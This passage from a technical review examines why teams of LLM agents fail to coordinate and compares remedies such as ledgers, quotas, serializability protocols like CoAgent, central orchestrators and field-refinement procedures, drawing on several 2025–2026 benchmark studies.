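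Even this test may not identify a single agent at fault in a coordination failure. In the school trip example, choosing either an earlier coach or the 14:00 tour would have prevented the failure. A tester who blames the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run will therefore blame whichever agent booked first. Reversing the order of the bookings would shift the blame to the other agent, even though neither agent's reasoning had changed. A more useful diagnosis would identify the missing exchange between them.

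### Separating poor coordination from weak components

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should validate whole runs in realistic conditions as well as individual components. It gives five reasons why component tests are not enough for agents: repeated runs differ, failures arise between components, goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to specify, the environment changes, and behaviour can drift after deployment. Its proposed validation covers behaviour, safety, reliability over time, evidence for regulators and interactions between agents.

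Of the 262 papers in the review, 105 mainly concern behaviour and only 14 concern reliability over time. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how good the evidence is. One person selected the papers, and the review's three case studies are constructed illustrations. The proposal is useful as a list of what to examine. However, finding out whether poor coordination or a weak component caused a failure requires comparisons, because even a complete record of the run does not show which it was.

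One way to investigate why a team failed is to give a single agent all the information the team had. If the agent also fails, the task may be too difficult for the model. If it succeeds, the team probably failed because of how it divided or exchanged the information. HiddenBench, CooperBench, TeamGym and Anthropic's hidden-profile test all use this control. This control does not show where the information was lost, and it is unreliable when there is more information than a single agent can handle.

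A fair comparison of teams and single agents also requires equal computing budgets. Anthropic had 45 agents search for software vulnerabilities as a group and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code independently. The group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21, a ratio of almost 13 to 1. But the group processed 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, so the group's advantage per token was about 3 to 1. About half of the group's findings came from code outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Without those findings, the ratio per token is about 1.5 to 1, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable.

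To test whether a particular component is at fault, engineers can replace it and keep everything else the same. A single replacement can still give the wrong answer. The travel service's journey times, for example, depend on whether its two components use the same units:

| | Speed in km/h | Speed in mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in kilometres | Correct | Wrong |
| Distance in miles | Wrong | Correct |

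An engineer who started with the metric pair and replaced only the distance component would conclude that the imperial version was defective, and one who started with the imperial pair would conclude the same about the metric version. The engineer has to test every combination to see that both versions work and that the fault lies in mixing them. The driving experiment that paired eight predictors with two planners used this design.

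Shekkizhar and colleagues also vary the scenario, the communication method, the harness and the model one at a time. They use the results to locate failures in particular parts of the system, but do not claim to have established general causes. For example, giving every agent a better model would improve both the agents' individual work and their communication, so the test would not show which improvement mattered.

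After a failed run, engineers can give one agent, on its own, the context it had in that run, and repeat this several times because its responses vary. The same test would show whether the agents in Shen and colleagues' teams were aligned. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark, also uses recorded failures, turning them into questions about whether a model can reason about what other agents know. Such tests hold the context fixed again, but engineers must first run the whole system to find out which context to test.

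## Ways to restore coordination and what they cost

The right repair for a coordination failure depends on what the system lacked. A spending limit may need an owner, and agents that change the same files may need a rule about whose work comes first. If the necessary facts are scattered, engineers can gather them in one place or work out which component needs which fact. They can also use fewer components, so there is less to coordinate.

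### Ledgers and quotas

In the school trip example, two agents shared a budget of 10 euros per pupil, and each spent 6. Heng compares two ways to prevent this overspending. One is a ledger that owns the budget, records all spending and enforces the total. The other is quotas, which divide the budget in advance.

| Amounts the agents request | Ledger | Quotas of 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Accepts both | Accept both |
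| 7 and 2 | Accepts both | Refuse the 7 |
| 6 and 6 | Accepts whichever comes first | Refuse both |

If each agent requests a whole number of euros from 0 to 10, 66 combinations of requests stay within the budget. The ledger permits all 66, while quotas of 5 euros each permit only 36. However, agents with quotas can spend without contacting anyone. With a ledger, every purchase has to wait for the central check, and no one can buy anything while the ledger is out of service. The ledger also approves whichever request arrives first, even if the other agent's purchase matters more.

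Heng also tried quotas on the TeamBench task with the limit of 20 commands, giving 14 to the agent that did the work and 6 to the agent that checked it. As with the ledger, no team exceeded the limit in five runs. The quota teams fully passed four runs and the ledger teams two, but the ledger teams also had to meet a sign-off requirement that Heng had switched off for the quota teams, so the experiment can't show which method leaves teams more productive.

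The same idea can work for limits other than money. The school could require every coach to arrive by 9:45 and every tour to start at 10:00 or later. Each agent could then check its own booking, and the class would never miss its tour. But the rule would forbid the cheap coach that arrives at 11:00, even when a 14:00 tour is available.

### Making parallel work equivalent to taking turns

A budget ledger would not have stopped the museum agent from acting on an outdated arrival time. Databases prevent such errors by enforcing serializability, which requires parallel operations to produce the same result as running them one at a time in some order.

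*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a coordination failure on a live system that ran several online services. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one service, using the same version as the original. Agent A listed the services before the trial copy existed, and Agent B read the version before Agent A repaired it. Both reported success, but the trial copy was running the faulty version. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have prevented this, because either B would have copied the repaired version or A would have found the faulty copy. Assigning each agent its own files would not have helped, because they were already changing different things.

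Databases have two standard ways to enforce serializability. With locking, a job reserves everything it reads or changes until it finishes, and other jobs that need the same data wait. With optimistic checks, jobs reserve nothing, but before a job's changes take effect, the system checks whether anything the job read has changed. If so, the job starts again.

Both methods are designed for short jobs. An agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model reasons, and agents tend to read widely, so they lock many things they will never change. Two agents can then deadlock, each waiting for something the other has locked. With optimistic checks, wide reading makes conflicts more likely, and each restart discards minutes of paid computation. The system must also hold back changes until the check, which it can't do with a command to a live service because the command takes effect immediately.

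CoAgent is software that sits between agents and their tools. It ranks the agents before they start and aims for the result they would have produced by working in that order. Three rules keep parallel work consistent with the ranking:

- When an agent reads a value, CoAgent includes changes by higher-ranked agents and leaves out changes by lower-ranked ones.
- If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps.
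- If two changes take effect in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right one, using an undo procedure that each tool must supply in advance.

Notifications go in only one direction because agents that notified each other could keep making corrections forever. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while another must set *y* to half of *x*. Every change by one would prompt a correction by the other. With a ranking, the higher-ranked agent sets its variable to half of the other's, the lower-ranked agent sets its own to half of that new value, and both stop.

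The faulty trial copy shows how the methods differ:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Correct result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Yes | No overlap |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 | No | Agent B copied the faulty version |
| Locking | 53.1 | Yes | Deadlock, after which B started again |
| Optimistic checks | 63.7 | Yes | B discarded about 32 seconds of work |
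| CoAgent | 32.8 | Yes | B changed the version and kept the rest |

Lyu and colleagues ran ten such pairs of tasks ten times with each method. Without coordination, only 13% of runs gave a correct result. Compared with running the agents in turn, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast and used 15% more tokens, but its share of correct results was about 5% lower. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast, while optimistic checks were slower and used 83% more tokens.

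Lyu and colleagues wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the results show how the methods perform when conflicts are common. If conflicts were rare, optimistic checks would seldom discard any work, and CoAgent's advantage over them would shrink.

Unlike the older methods, CoAgent also relies on agents to judge their notifications correctly for its guarantee to hold. In 5 of the 100 runs, an agent failed to do so. The tests used a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, so stronger models may make fewer such mistakes. S-Bus does not rely on the agent's judgement, but it makes the agent read again and retry.

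Every tool must also declare what it reads and changes, which rules out ordinary command-line access. CoAgent delays actions that have no undo procedure, such as payments and emails, until all higher-ranked agents have finished. An agent that has to pay a deposit may therefore lose the benefit of working in parallel.

Even perfect serializability only makes parallel work as good as taking turns, so a shared budget would still need a ledger or quotas.

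### Bringing information together

A shared workspace is a store that several components read from and write to instead of sending one another separate messages. In 2021, Goyal and colleagues proposed one for modules inside a neural network. The modules competed to write to a small workspace, and all of them then received its contents. Project Sid, a 2024 experiment by the company Altera with agents in the game Minecraft, used a controller module for a similar purpose. Each agent's modules, such as those for talking and acting, ran at the same time, so the agent could promise one thing and do another. The controller took in condensed information from the other modules, made the main decisions and broadcast them. In both designs, the limited space forces the system to select what matters, but anything left out can't influence the other modules.

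*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling teams of two to four robots on 240 of its 897 simulated household tasks. The tasks covered dividing chores, doing steps in the right order, sharing a tool and passing objects along. Under central planning, one model combined the robots' information and planned for the whole team. Under the other method, each robot had its own agent, and the agents chose their actions at the same time. Central planning worked better, and letting the separate agents exchange messages closed only part of the gap. Removing the camera images made little difference, which suggests that planning as a team was harder than recognising objects.

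The benchmark also scores how well a team coordinated, separately from whether it completed the task. For a shared tool, the score is

(1 − *c*/*a*) × min(1, *M*\*/*L*),

where *a* is the number of attempts to use the tool, *c* is the number of collisions, *M*\* is the length of a reference plan and *L* is the number of steps the team took. A team with 2 collisions in 10 attempts that took 25 steps instead of 20 would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if it finished the meal.

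Heng found a similar benefit from pooling when agents decided which terms in different vocabularies meant the same thing. Matches that look consistent within each pair of vocabularies can contradict one another once combined, for example by linking a term through two other vocabularies to a different term in its own vocabulary. One agent that could see all the proposed matches left no such contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each handled one pair of vocabularies, contradictions remained in 9 of the 40 merged results. A check of all the matches together found all nine, but the repair removed 47 matches when one per contradiction would have been enough, and the overall accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

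### How much a central agent limits errors

A central agent can also check the others' work before using it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Central teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work. Agents in decentralised teams debated with each other, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents.

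Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each trace, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Failure rates differed much less. On the four benchmarks with the most data, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. The reported scores imply that centralized teams failed about 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

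The estimated amplification also did not significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other factors, such as efficiency. The results support using an orchestrator instead of combining unchecked answers, but they do not show that an orchestrator prevents three quarters of all errors.

### Giving each component the facts it needs

Pooling all information is often impractical, so Heng examines how to choose a sufficient set of fields, which are items of information such as a price or an approval. As with a harness's summary, a set is sufficient if situations with the same values for those fields always have the same valid actions.

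Finding the smallest sufficient set of fields is hard. Any two situations with different valid actions must differ in at least one chosen field. Each field separates some of these pairs, so finding the fewest fields that separate them all is a version of the set cover problem. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Trying every combination is easy with 12 fields, which have 4,096 combinations, but 40 fields have more than a trillion.

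Heng avoids this difficulty by accepting a set that is sufficient but may not be the smallest. The procedure, called refinement, would work like this for the museum agent:

1. Start with no fields, and look for two situations that look the same but have different valid actions. If the coach arrives at 9:30, the 10:00 tour is valid, and if it arrives at 11:00, that tour is not.
2. Add the cheapest field that separates the two situations, here the arrival time.
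3. Search again. If a booking also needs the teacher's approval, two situations can have the same arrival time but different valid actions, so add a field for approval.
4. When no such pair remains, try removing each field, starting with the most expensive, and leave it out if the rest are still sufficient.

Each round adds a new field, so the procedure eventually stops. If no available field separates a pair, it reports the problem as unresolved, which means the system needs a new source of information.

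Heng's Study X tested refinement on 200 simulated purchasing projects, each with about 12 possible fields. The rules changed two or three times during each project, for example to require extra approval for hazardous materials. A program checked every possible purchase at each step, using different sets of fields.

| Fields and rules used | Cost of fields | Invalid purchases accepted | Valid purchases blocked |
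|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, current rules | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Original fields, original rules | 19.5% | 3,961 | 0 |
| Original fields, current rules | 19.5% | 0 | 2,618 |
| Refinement repeated after each rule change | 28.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 25.5% | 0 | 0 |

The last column excludes valid purchases that even the full set of fields could not confirm. In 50 projects, the final rule froze some purchases, but no field showed whether the freeze applied. Refinement reported all of these cases as unresolved.

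The zeros for refinement follow from its design, because it stops only when an exact search finds no remaining pair. The more useful result is that its cost was close to the minimum. The study used no language models, and its projects were small enough for a program to list every possible situation. To use the procedure on a real system, engineers would first have to describe the system's situations and rules, and the procedure would miss any field that matters only because of a rule they left out.

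### Using fewer components

A single agent has no teammates to misinform, but it can still lose information between its own steps. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same limit on total steps. They tested nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Type of task | Single agent | Central team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
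| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |

Teams helped most when the task divided naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings. Every type of team did worse than a single agent at crafting objects in Minecraft, which takes a few steps that depend on one another. A team might assign one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks (scoring 66.4%) and web research (34.7%).

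An equal number of steps did not mean equal token use. Kim and colleagues write that they matched total tokens, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many as single agents. If the second statement is right, the comparison gave the teams an advantage.

The paper suggests using a single agent if it already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This fits the results for crafting and software repairs, but decentralised teams improved on a single agent that completed 62.9% of office tasks. Measuring coordination did little to improve predictions of success. A model based on the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, and adding the coordination measures raised this to only 36.3%. The full model, which also included the single agent's score and interactions between the factors,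 reached 37.3%.

Heng's results on TeamBench also give little reason to prefer a team. Across three tasks, single agents with the same command budget averaged a partial score of 0.873, against 0.820 for ordinary teams and 0.865 for teams whose harness enforced the rules. In a separate analysis of published TeamBench runs, teams passed 36.0% and fully informed single agents 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison counts runs that failed only for lack of a formal sign-off as passes, because single agents often forgot to write one.

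A fair comparison of designs should also keep the available information the same, since a team that runs more searches may do better because it knows more. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* attempts such a comparison of five ways of organising agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, the same tools and the same prompt template. The agents forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions without searching the web. Before the test, the researchers predicted how each design would affect two aspects of accuracy: whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. Three of the five predictions were right about the direction of the effect. Two designs offered the best combinations of accuracy and cost, but no difference between designs remained statistically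 significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study shows how to make such a comparison, but 100 questions were too few to rank the designs.

### Whether stronger models will remove the problem

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models become more capable. Heng argues that some failures will remain however capable the model is, because no amount of reasoning can reveal a fact missing from its context. If the harness has sufficient, up-to-date information and checks every action as it takes effect, even a weak model can't commit an invalid action, though more of its proposals would be refused.

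These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different causes. More capable models can be better at sharing what they know. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, Mythos 5 chose correctly far more often than the other models. Kim and colleagues also found that more capable models did better in every arrangement, and that using a team helped less when a single agent already did well. Stronger models may therefore prevent some coordination failures by making teams unnecessary.

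*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can coordinate without earlier agreement. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or off, which uses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

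"On" could mean either animal. If Bob is equally likely to interpret it either way, guessing earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat. In one game, GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant the dog, so the pair lost. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average.

Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The small Qwen3-14B usually made the safe choice, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall but made some smaller models less likely to do so. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

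This result counts against the idea that coordination improves automatically with general ability. It also does not support Heng's argument, because Alice had a safe action available and all the information she needed to choose it. A better model could solve this game, and some already do.

Hayler and colleagues also found a simple remedy. When they gave both agents the same written principles for coordinating with an unfamiliar partner, the agents consistently chose to remove the wall. However, the developers of the two agents would have to agree on these principles in advance. Removing the wall is also the safe choice, earning 5 points instead of the 10 the agents would have earned if they had shared a meaning for the light.

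The trial copy of the faulty service is harder to classify. Lyu and colleagues write that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. Yet Agent A's final check listed the new copy, and Agent A decided that the copy was outside its task. A more careful agent might have looked at the copy's version and repaired it. But if Agent B had created the copy just after the final check, even a careful Agent A would have missed it.

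The two positions also differ on the limit of 20 commands. A better model might stop when the count reaches 20, but if two agents both see a count of 19 and each run one more command, the total is 21. Capable agents could prevent this by agreeing on quotas or taking turns, which would give the system the coordination mechanism it lacked.

Models can already build parts of such mechanisms. In a separate test of CoAgent, an agent created 25 tools over 71 tasks, and all 12 of the tools that changed the system had a working undo procedure. Lyu and colleagues had assigned the agent that job, so the test does not show whether agents would build such safeguards unprompted.
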